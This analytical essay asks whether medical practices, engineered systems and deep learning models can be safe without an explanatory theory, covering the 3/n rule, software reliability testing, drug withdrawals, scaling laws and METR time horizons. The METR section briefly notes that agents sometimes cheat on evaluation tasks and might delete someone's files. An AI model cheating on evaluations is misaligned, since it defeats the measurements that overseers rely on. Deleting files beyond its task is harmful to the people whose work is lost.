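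Understanding a treatment's main danger helps make it safer, even if nobody knows how the treatment works. Doctors had no antidote to a paracetamol overdose until researchers worked out how the drug poisons the liver. Safety also depends on counting the harm. Anaesthetists had been using ether and its successors for more than a century before Beecher and Todd's count showed how many patients anaesthesia was killing.

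### Which conditions can replace one another

Only anaesthesia with inhaled gases meets all eight conditions. The other practices have stayed in use without meeting some of them, usually because something else served the same purpose as the missing conditions.

A wide safety margin can make measurement unnecessary, which is why shops can sell paracetamol, but not lithium, without requiring blood tests.

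A technology can change and stay safe if it is tested again. A manufacturer that changes the spacing grids in a reactor's fuel bundle, for example, tests the new bundle and refits the limit. Close observation can replace a dosing rule, but only if mild signs come before serious harm. Trautner and Noack relied on it when they cut a patient's lithium at the first signs of poisoning, before anyone had agreed on a target level.

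Early warning signs can compensate for failures that take a long time to appear. A blood paracetamol level measured four hours after an overdose indicates who is likely to suffer liver damage days later, and the thickness of a brake pad shows how much use it has left. But someone has to know what to measure, and doctors could decide which paracetamol levels called for treatment only after linking blood levels to the liver damage that followed.

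If people cannot stop or reverse something once it has begun, they can test it beforehand under worse conditions than they expect. A pilot who brakes at the end of a runway cannot try again, so manufacturers test nearly worn-out brakes at the highest energy they may have to absorb.

Recording harm and acting on it are much harder to replace. Doctors and engineers corrected the failures described above only after someone noticed the harm, traced it to a cause and persuaded others to change what they did. Without such people, a practice could still stay safe by luck, but nobody would know it was safe.

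There must also be some setting where failures are tolerable. Operators can't find a reactor's safe power by letting the fuel overheat, but a laboratory can overheat electrically heated rods and lose only the rods. If even one failure would be intolerable and no test resembled real use closely enough, people would have to rely on a wide safety margin or an explanatory theory. Six practices aren't enough to prove that these two conditions are strictly necessary, but none of the six has stayed safe for long without them.

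### How far a clean record goes

People often defend something they can't explain by pointing out that it has never gone wrong. The 3/n rule limits what they can conclude from that, and it follows from a short calculation. If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

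(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations.

A record of 10,000 uses without a failure therefore supports a failure rate below 3 in 10,000. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes three million uses without a failure. The world's hospitals give that many general anaesthetics in about four days, but a surgeon who does 200 operations a year would need 15,000 years to reach that number. With one failure in n uses, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

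The calculation holds only if future uses resemble past ones. A treatment's safe record in healthy adults, for example, provides little evidence that it is safe for frail ones.

The uses must also be independent. Suppose a hospital uses 100 machines 100 times each, and a hidden defect would make a machine fail every time. The 10,000 uses then count as only 100 independent trials, one per machine, and the bound is 3 in 100.

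Finally, users must notice the failures. If they notice only one in ten, 10,000 uses with no noticed failure support an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 1,000, instead of 3 in 10,000. When a study reports that a treatment caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long.

Serious harm can go unnoticed for years. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, studied medicines that regulators or manufacturers withdrew between 1953 and 2013. Half of them had been on sale for eight years or more before anyone published a report of the harm. For medicines launched after 1960, the median delay was four years. Withdrawals were also significantly rarer in African countries than elsewhere. Many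 of those countries have weak systems for tracking side effects, so a lack of reported harm there may mean only that nobody was recording it.

Some harms also occur without the treatment, and the 3/n rule doesn't help when those harms are common. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller suspected of damaging the liver. If none of the 1,250 patients had developed liver problems, the researchers could have used the rule to put the rate below 2.4 in 1,000. But they expected about 16 liver problems from other causes in a group that size, so they added a comparison group.

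The bound is also not a best estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators tell companies to use the rule when a side effect first appears after a drug goes on sale, which can make a rare effect look more common than it is. Treating the bound as the likely rate can even lead to a more dangerous choice. If a new drug has harmed none of its first 100 patients, its bound is 3 percent. A doctor who took that as the likely rate would prefer an old drug known to harm 1 percent, although the new one may well be safer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against such caution and recommends combining the clean record with other knowledge, such as how often similar drugs cause harm. That is sensible, but it can be hard to tell which drugs are similar when nobody knows the mechanism.

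### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

None of the medical practices has to meet the strictest safety standards used in engineering. ECT kills about 2 patients per 100,000 treatments, a rate high enough for researchers to measure by counting deaths. Aircraft designers, by contrast, must commonly keep the rate of a failure that could destroy an airliner below one per billion flight hours. Even at one per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure.

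Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to show by testing that flight software is this reliable. They required a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, which means an average of about ten billion hours between failures. The expected time until the first failure is then:

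| Copies under test | Expected time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate, so a proper test would take even longer.

Programmers normally fix each fault they find, so they might hope to extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent as the programmers removed six faults. For software that handles ten inputs a second, the requirement is about 3 failures per million billion inputs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet it, and the last fault would take about 340,000 years to show up. For the other five programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

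Software gets harder to improve by testing because testers first find the faults that cause frequent failures. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives an example from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the testers had run the software for 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70, so each improvement took proportionally more testing than the one before. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

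Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean record means for someone who knows nothing else about a program. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so 1,000 clean hours give even odds of another 1,000 and only a 10 percent chance of another 9,000. They chose a particular way of representing complete ignorance, and a statistician could choose another. But no reasonable choice would close a gap of several orders of magnitude between what testing shows and what an airliner needs. Someone who wants to justify a claim of a million hours from a test of 1,000 hours must essentially have believed the claim beforehand.

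Engineers sometimes try to get around this by building redundant systems. If three teams each write a version of a program and the aircraft follows the majority, the system fails only when at least two versions are wrong at once. Suppose each version fails once in a million inputs. If the failures are independent, two or more will coincide about three times in a trillion inputs. At one input a second, the risk over an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, it could be as high as about one in 100.

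In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs, and versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard, so different programmers get them wrong. Testing is unlikely to reveal these shared failures in very reliable software. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers might then assume independence and underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300.

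Other engineers can draw on evidence that software developers mostly lack. A bridge that carries twice the expected load will almost certainly carry the expected load, because steel responds to stress in a continuous way. Software has no comparable measure of stress, and a program that handles a million difficult inputs correctly may still fail on an easy one. Builders of bridges and engines can also change a trusted design a little at a time, whereas even a small repair to software can introduce a worse fault.

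Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on extremely dependable software. British nuclear inspectors at the time would not accept a claim that safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower risk also needed separate protection. Separate protection is one way to meet the table's condition that each failure be limited.

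Testing is more practical for systems that are rarely called on. Butler and Finelli calculated that software handling one input a day could pass the same test in about 16 months if each trial took a tenth of a second. Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests feasible. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini say that testing is then limited by doubts about the simulation, such as whether the program that marks the answers is correct. They also reject the fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands that some readers attribute to them, because the achievable figure depends on the system and the evidence.

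Littlewood and Strigini argue that good practice doesn't guarantee a good result, and that the software industry has collected little evidence of how often it succeeds. They are answering engineers who conclude that failure probabilities for design faults are meaningless and that certifiers should simply require good practice. They seem right that declining to estimate a risk does not make it smaller. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that an international safety standard highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

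### Counting the practices that failed

Littlewood and Strigini give another formula, for judging a method that has succeeded every time so far. Someone who starts out ignorant of its success rate should, after n successes in n attempts, put the chance of success next time at

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule of succession does not give a valid estimate here, because the six practices were chosen from techniques that had already lasted. A search for long-established treatments would have missed one that doctors gave up after a year. It would therefore be wrong to treat the six as six successes in six attempts and conclude that the next technique without a theory has a 7/8 chance, or about 88 percent, of becoming safe enough.

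Medicine has the best figures on what happens to the rest. New drugs go through small trials that mainly test safety (phase I), trials that look for signs of benefit (phase II) and large trials that test whether the benefit is real (phase III). Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports pass rates of 47, 28 and 55 percent for the three phases between 2014 and 2023. Regulators approved 92 percent of the drugs that companies then submitted. At these rates, of 1,000 drugs entering phase I, about 470 would reach phase II, 130 phase III and 67 the market.

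Clinical development success rates vary by disease. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* reports 19.1 percent for blood disorders and 4.5 percent for respiratory disease. Norstella describes a steady fall in the overall rate, while IQVIA (2026) reports that success rates are now stable.

The failure rate has been high since the 1960s. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, combined 25 publications and found that about 90 percent of candidates failed in the 1960s, 80 percent in the 1980s and 91 percent in the 2000s and 2010s. Early figures came from surveys of a few companies and later ones from large databases, so the dip in the 1980s is less certain than the general level. On average, 77 percent of failures had biological causes, mostly too little benefit or too much harm, and the rest were commercial or unexplained. The team blames unreliable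 animal tests for many of the failures, and several of its members belong to groups that oppose animal testing. That explanation is disputable, but their failure rates agree well with Norstella's.

The selection of safe medicines continues after approval. Onakpoya and colleagues found 462 medicines that regulators or manufacturers had withdrawn because of suspected harm, most often to the liver. Deaths contributed to the decision in 114 cases. Half had been on sale for at least 18 years before any country withdrew them, and half of those launched after 1960 had been on sale for at least ten. In 71 percent of cases, the best evidence of harm was case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to individual patients. Only 43 medicines were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in a single country.

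*US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) counts 166 drugs removed from the US market between 1955 and 2026. The FDA withdrew 78 of them and manufacturers discontinued the other 88, some for purely commercial reasons. Counting only the FDA's withdrawals would miss some dangerous drugs. For example, encainide was one of the drugs that increased deaths in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, and its manufacturer took it off the market. Neither review divides its count by the number of medicines ever sold, so neither gives the chance that an approved drug will later be withdrawn.

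Selection can make a clean record misleading even when every use was independent and users noticed every failure. Suppose doctors give each of 1,000 remedies to 10,000 patients, and each remedy seriously harms an average of 4 patients in 10,000. By luck, about 18 of the remedies will harm nobody. Someone who looked only at those 18 would wrongly conclude from the 3/n rule that each harms fewer than 3 patients in 10,000.

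Luck can't explain why anaesthesia and paracetamol lasted. People have used both many millions of times since they became established, and those later uses are fresh evidence, so selection does little to weaken the case for either.

The techniques that lasted provide no evidence about whether techniques without a theory usually turn out safe enough. Whether 90 of every 100 such techniques are safe enough to last or only 10 are, a historian who studies the ones that lasted will find that all of them are safe.

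The eight conditions have a similar problem, because most of the withdrawn medicines probably met several of them and were still unsafe. Factories made the drugs to a constant standard, patients took known doses, and doctors could stop prescribing them. Meeting those conditions allowed people to discover the harm and end it, often after many years.

The failure figures also don't show that unexplained drugs are especially dangerous. Companies design many candidates to act on a particular protein for well-argued reasons, and most of those fail too. To find out whether a known mechanism makes a drug safer, researchers would have to follow explained and unexplained drugs from approval onward. They could start with the recent approvals that Lau and Seifert classified, 49 of which had an unclear mechanism, and compare how many drugs in each group regulators or manufacturers later withdraw for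 harm. But even if none of the 49 were ever withdrawn, the withdrawal rate for such drugs could still be as high as about 6 percent by the 3/n rule.

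## Predictive rules in deep learning and the prospects for a theory

Engineers know far more about a neural network than doctors know about lithium. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the network's ingredients: the architecture (the chain of calculations), the training data, the loss to be reduced and the rule for updating the weights. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," they write, and they attribute the lack of a theory to complexity.

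Engineers can also run a finished network to see exactly what it does with one input, but like a simulation of a single pipe, this gives the answer for only that case. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about a theory, but they concede that engineers found most training methods by trial and error. Because engineers can't derive a network's performance from its design and training, they use scaling laws to plan.

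### The Chinchilla scaling law

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, and fitted the formula

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and endless text, because the next word can't always be predicted. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite network and finite text.

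The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The team then trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives

L = 1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.94 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−1.94), or about 14 percent.

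The formula also shows how to divide a computing budget. Training takes about 6ND operations, so at a fixed budget, doubling the network means halving the text. The loss is lowest when a small shift from one to the other makes no difference, which happens when

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 on the left and 0.046 on the right, so a smaller network trained on more text should have done better. This conflicted with the team's two other methods, which supported the 20 tokens per weight that it had used. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published fit implied about 70 tokens per weight.

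"Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt" re-estimated the constants in the Chinchilla scaling law. Without the original data, it used 245 results recovered from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. It found that the original team's fitting program had stopped too early, which one of that team's lead authors confirmed. The original paper had also rounded β, the exponent for the amount of training text, from 0.2849 to 0.28. For a typical amount of text, this inflates the data term in the formula by about 13 percent. The early stop also made the constants look much too certain. Such narrow error ranges would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the team probably had fewer than 500.

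| Constants | E | Size term | Data term | Loss for Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Same fit, before rounding | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Refitted in 2024 | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

With the refitted constants, the two sides of the budget equation are almost equal for Chinchilla, which is consistent with 20 tokens per weight. The predicted loss hardly changed, but the data term fell by more than half. A law can therefore predict the loss well and still lead a company to allocate its computing budget badly.

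### Revisions to the formula

Researchers are still revising the constants. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refitted the same 245 results with a formula that treats a network's width and depth separately. Another of Hoffmann's methods compares networks of different sizes trained with the same amount of computation, fits a parabola to their losses and takes its lowest point as the best size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in this method too.

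The formula itself may be wrong. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that general-purpose curve-fitting methods, including a small neural network, fitted the 245 results better than the Chinchilla formula, although they gave a similar division of the budget. And because the formula simply adds its terms together, it implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the network. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that larger networks gain more from it. They proposed

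L = (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k + E

which reduces to the Chinchilla formula when k = 1.

They compared the formulas on 134 training runs of their own. Within the range of the fitted runs, the average error was 0.8 percent for the Chinchilla formula and 0.3 percent for the new one. For three larger runs, each using at least ten times as much computing as any run in the fit, the errors were 5.2 and 0.7 percent. On a loss of 1.94, a 5 percent error is about 0.1, which is more than the Chinchilla model would have gained from infinitely many weights. On another group's data, however, the new formula was barely better at extrapolating (2.3 percent against 2.5), and that test had only seven runs. Companies plan much larger networks than these, and at that scale the two formulas give values for the best number of tokens per weight that differ by a factor of 100.

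Nobody knows why a network's loss falls as a power of its size, or what sets the exponents. Researchers fit the exponents to data, as engineers do with the friction factors of pipes, but the engineers know the equations that their factors follow from. Simon and colleagues suggest that the exponents might depend on how many independent ways the data can vary, or on how much rarer each successive skill is in the text. The architecture and the training method may also matter. No existing account can reliably predict the exponents of a realistic network in advance.

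### Carrying training settings from small networks to large ones

Repeating a large training run with twenty different learning rates would take too much compute, so engineers try to find the best settings on a small network. With ordinary methods, those settings don't work well on the large network, because the best learning rate falls as the layers get wider.

Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to correct for width. They wrote the learning rate as

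η = η₀ × width^c

and asked which exponents would let an infinitely wide network keep learning without its numbers exploding. Every workable choice led to one of two outcomes. Either the network's internal responses to an input stayed frozen during training, or they changed as it learned. Networks need them to change for most tasks, and that requirement fixes the exponents. The best η₀ then stays nearly the same at all large widths, so engineers can find it on a narrow network and use it on a wide one.

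This is probably the best example so far of theory giving engineers a usable rule. But the derivation assumes infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues admit that it does not fully explain why the rule works so well at the widths people use. Engineers could also have found a similar rule by testing networks of several widths, so the rule's success is only modest evidence that a deeper theory is coming.

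### Abilities, unfamiliar inputs and harmful behaviour

Users care about what a model can do, and its loss is a poor guide to that. If a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will succeed in 0.6 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step it will succeed in 37 percent, and at 99.9 percent it will succeed in 90 percent. Steady improvement in the steps can therefore look like the sudden arrival of an ability. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, mention work suggesting that some reported jumps in language models come from the choice of measure in this way. To forecast the jump, an engineer would need the error rate per step on that particular task, which a scaling law doesn't supply.

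The loss is also an average over a very large amount of text, so it barely reflects how a model handles rare inputs. If the loss on one passage in a million were 10 instead of 2, the average would rise by 0.000008, far less than the error of any scaling law. The test passages usually resemble the training text, so a model could match its predicted loss exactly and still fail on an input unlike anything in its training data, such as the altered photograph of a cat that Google's classifier labelled guacamole.

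Harmful behaviour is harder still to predict from the loss, because the loss measures how well a network predicts a reply, whether the reply is cruel or kind. Later training on whole answers also changes a model's behaviour in ways that the original scaling law does not cover. Companies can test the finished model, but 10,000 harmless answers only put the rate of harmful ones below about 3 in 10,000, and only for similar requests. To forecast rarer failures from a sample that small, they have to assume that the pattern among common failures continues among rare ones, which may have different causes.

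### METR's time horizons

The best-known rule about abilities comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people, most of them programmers, do a large set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. An AI agent, a model with tools that let it work through many steps, then tries each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, roughly

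chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^c)

where t is the time a person needs and c the steepness. The time horizon h is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of the task, and agents usually finish much faster than people do.

The time horizon on METR's earlier chart doubled every four months, or rose eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR had warned that its older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart with tasks that take people far longer, and some abilities were still growing exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

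The doubling time has not been constant. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR noted that the horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. That trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Cotra guessed 24 because progress seemed to be speeding up. Less than two months later a new model reached about 12 hours, one doubling short of the year-end forecast, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent range from about 5 to 66 hours.

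The trend is more robust than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimates also shifted when METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, a change that METR (2026) attributed mainly to the new tasks and to chance.

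The meaning of a doubling is also uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart may hide changes in how fast the models are improving.

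METR's rule covers tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. On such tasks in coding and optimisation, the models now usually match or beat the skilled people tested. They do worse where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that in METR's newer tests, staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

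The gap may be very large in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark forecasts with data OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. For September 2026, Naam gives a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success, compared with about 12 minutes in OpenAI's internal data and 9 minutes in Google's, which makes it 133 and 177 times as long. These ratios are uncertain because Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from a different index of AI ability, and requests inside a company may include some that nobody could fulfil. But METR also found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and even a tenth of Naam's gap would matter to someone planning to hand real work to AI.

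A model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, does not show which tasks it will fail. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. METR doesn't publish the length of task that a model completes 99 percent of the time, because measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short.

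The trend describes capability, not safety. METR's reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and rescore them, so a model that often cheats could have the same horizon as one that never does. The horizon also leaves out anything else an agent did during a task, such as deleting someone's files. If anything, a longer horizon gives more reason to worry about harmful behaviour, since the agent can also finish longer harmful tasks.

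### The case that a theory is emerging

Simon and colleagues expect a theory of how training works to emerge, and they offer five lines of evidence. The theory, which they call learning mechanics, would describe averages rather than individual parts, as the physics of gases does.

Some simplified networks can be solved exactly. Take a network that only multiplies its input by two weights, both equal to w, and let a = w² be their combined strength. If the data call for a strength s, training in very small steps changes w at the rate w(s − a), so

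rate of change of a = 2a(s − a)

The strength grows slowly at first, then speeds up and levels off at s, which it reaches sooner when s is larger. A bigger network of this kind therefore learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Realistic networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. But a linear network can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, however many layers it has, and most uses of deep learning require more than that.

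Large networks may also be easier to analyse if researchers treat their size as infinite, as Yang's group did with width. Many theorists believe that practical networks roughly approximate infinite ones. Simon and colleagues say this view would be wrong if finite size had a benefit, other than saving resources, that engineers could not get any other way.

Training follows measured laws other than scaling laws. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss, a training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by (1 − ηS), where S is the valley's curvature. The steps therefore settle only if S is below 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. In experiments that used all the data at every step, the curvature rose during training until it reached about 2/η and then stayed there. It stops rising because the steps start to overshoot, which pushes the weights towards flatter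 regions. Theorists can't yet explain why it rises in realistic networks.

The fourth line of evidence is that theorists can work out what some training settings do. Besides the rule for width, they have derived a rule engineers already used for batch size, the number of examples in each step. In the simplest training method, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps leaves the path of the weights almost unchanged.

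Different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more similar to those of vision models. If the similarity comes from the data, one theory might cover many networks. But newer work has found that the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

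Most of this evidence concerns averages over training, and much of it explains patterns that had already been measured. The solved networks are much simpler than a language model, and the scaling laws for language models remain unexplained. Still, a theory of some aspects of training seems likely.

### Replies to sceptics

Researchers have sought a theory of deep learning for decades, and a sceptic may conclude that none exists. Simon and colleagues answer that large networks have worked well only recently, that many more people now study them and that most sciences took decades to mature. This is a fair answer, but researchers could still give it in twenty years if they had found no theory by then.

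Some object that solvable networks are too primitive to explain language models. Simon and colleagues reply that partial theories can help before a complete one exists, and they point to the rules for choosing training settings. Others say that researchers need a theory of data, since a network learns whatever structure the data contain. Simon and colleagues agree, and want a theory of data as well as a theory of networks.

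They also consider whether AI will work out the theory before people do. They think AI is unlikely to do so suddenly and alone, and add that people who oversee AI will need an account they can understand. The first claim now looks less plausible, because AI systems solved the Navier-Stokes problem within months of its being made. However, that problem came with an exact statement of what to prove, which the search for a theory of deep learning lacks.

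Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that much of the existing research leads to such a theory. They examine three famous puzzles. In double descent, a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to handle new ones. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large network contains a small one that could have learned equally well alone. The papers that introduced these ideas had over 7,000 citations by June 2025. Yet double descent generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models, and researchers see grokking mainly in small artificial problems. They usually have to train the whole large network to find a lottery ticket, so the small network doesn't save them that training.

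Jeffares and van der Schaar still think such puzzles are useful for testing broad theories, but see little value in explaining each one separately. Their criticism applies less to learning rates and scaling laws, which matter in every large training run.

### Whether a trained network has a short description

A more fundamental objection is that a trained network may be too complicated for any compact theory of what it does. Simon and colleagues make a good argument for this in a footnote. They ask the reader to write a function that tells dogs from cats using the pixels of a photograph, and say that people invented deep learning because such functions are so hard to write. If there were a short formula for recognising a cat, engineers could have used it instead of training a network.

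Language models are also hard to describe briefly. A model that can answer a million unrelated questions must store something about each of them, and any description that gives all the answers must include those facts. Some of what a network does is surely more regular. It might do arithmetic by a short method, for example, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to find the working parts inside trained networks, have identified some such methods. Nobody knows how much of a large model's behaviour is regular in this way.

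Simon and colleagues do not aim to describe everything a network does. A physicist can calculate the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. They compare their project to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals to psychology. This makes their claim that there will be a theory easier to defend, but also narrows it. A theory of averages may leave out the particular behavior someone needs to understand, such as a harmful answer.

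### What would count as success

Simon and colleagues name ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within a decade. One is to predict the exponents of scaling laws from measurements of the data, architecture and training method. Others are to remove the need to tune training settings and to define precisely what a "feature" inside a network is. They also want the theory to give AI safety work a rigorous foundation, mainly by supporting mechanistic interpretability.

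Jeffares and van der Schaar consider a theory successful if it helps people in situations other than the one it was made for. They recommend that researchers register their predictions before running an experiment. Scaling laws would suit this well. A theorist could calculate the exponents for a new kind of data without fitting any networks to it and publish them, and engineers could then train the networks and compare the results with the predictions. A few correct predictions would be much stronger evidence for a theory than another explanation of the Chinchilla results.

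Even that would not be enough to tell whether a model is safe. That would require a theory that predicts, from a network's training or its weights, what it will do with untried requests, or at least how often it will do something harmful. None of the ten open problems is directly about finding such a theory.

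## The argument from older practices to deep learning

Companies already sell models whose rare failures no theory can predict. People who defend this often point to medicine and engineering, where unexplained techniques have worked for decades. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People have long used many useful things safely without an explanatory theory.
2. Deep learning resembles those things in the ways that kept them safe.
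3. So people can use deep learning safely without an explanatory theory.

The first premise is true of anaesthesia, lithium and the rest as doctors and engineers now use them. It was much less true early on, when lithium killed one of Cade's first patients. It also covers only the techniques that lasted, so it shows that an unexplained technique can become safe enough but not how often that happens. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, and people who make the argument seldom say which resemblances they mean.

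### LeCun and Rahimi on alchemy

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, called current machine learning practice alchemy in an award speech at a leading conference in the field. Rahimi complained that engineers relied on methods that worked without understanding why they did. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, found this insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun answered that inventions have almost always come before their theories. People had telescopes before a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. LeCun argued that this happens because theorists rarely study anything complicated until it has practical importance.

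LeCun also said that putting theory first had led most researchers to drop neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked. Nobody could prove that training one would reach a good solution, so researchers turned to methods with proofs.

These examples show that an invention can be useful before anyone explains it, but LeCun's reply doesn't address safety. Steam boilers exploded often in the nineteenth century, and an explosion on the riverboat *Sultana* in 1865 killed more than a thousand people. Engineers later made boilers safe mainly through building codes and inspections, which supports the argument from older practices, but they did so only after many deaths.

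In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and speed up research, and added that "Math for math's sake won't help." He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems about small building blocks, so that newcomers could learn what experts know by intuition. This is closer to Durand and Lesley's propeller tests than to an explanatory theory. Neither Rahimi nor LeCun wanted engineers to stop using methods they could not explain.

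### London's comparison with lithium

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London applied the argument to medical AI, in reply to ethicists who held that hospitals should not use systems whose diagnoses can't be explained. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still can't explain how lithium works. Medical explanations often turn out to be wrong, so careful testing is a better guide than a plausible mechanism. If a hospital picks a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, more patients will get the wrong diagnosis. London would allow an unexplained system only for the tasks on which researchers have tested it.

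*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) makes the same comparison with paracetamol, an unfortunate example because doctors understand the drug's main danger well. The article's better point is that clinicians who use a model that offers explanations seem to become worse at catching its major errors, perhaps because the explanations make them overconfident.

The philosopher Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, calls the comparison between opaque models and lithium "inapt", because a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient led to that choice and can look up the ages and success rates in the trials. A doctor who passes on an opaque model's recommendation doesn't know whether the patient's age counted heavily or not at all. Chan would still allow AI for patients with little to lose, or as a "co-pilot" whose suggestions the doctor can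 confirm independently. *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) argues that when hospitals use AI to ration care, fairness requires an explanation as well as accuracy. Both objections concern what doctors owe their patients, so they are weaker against the claim that a well-tested model can be safe.

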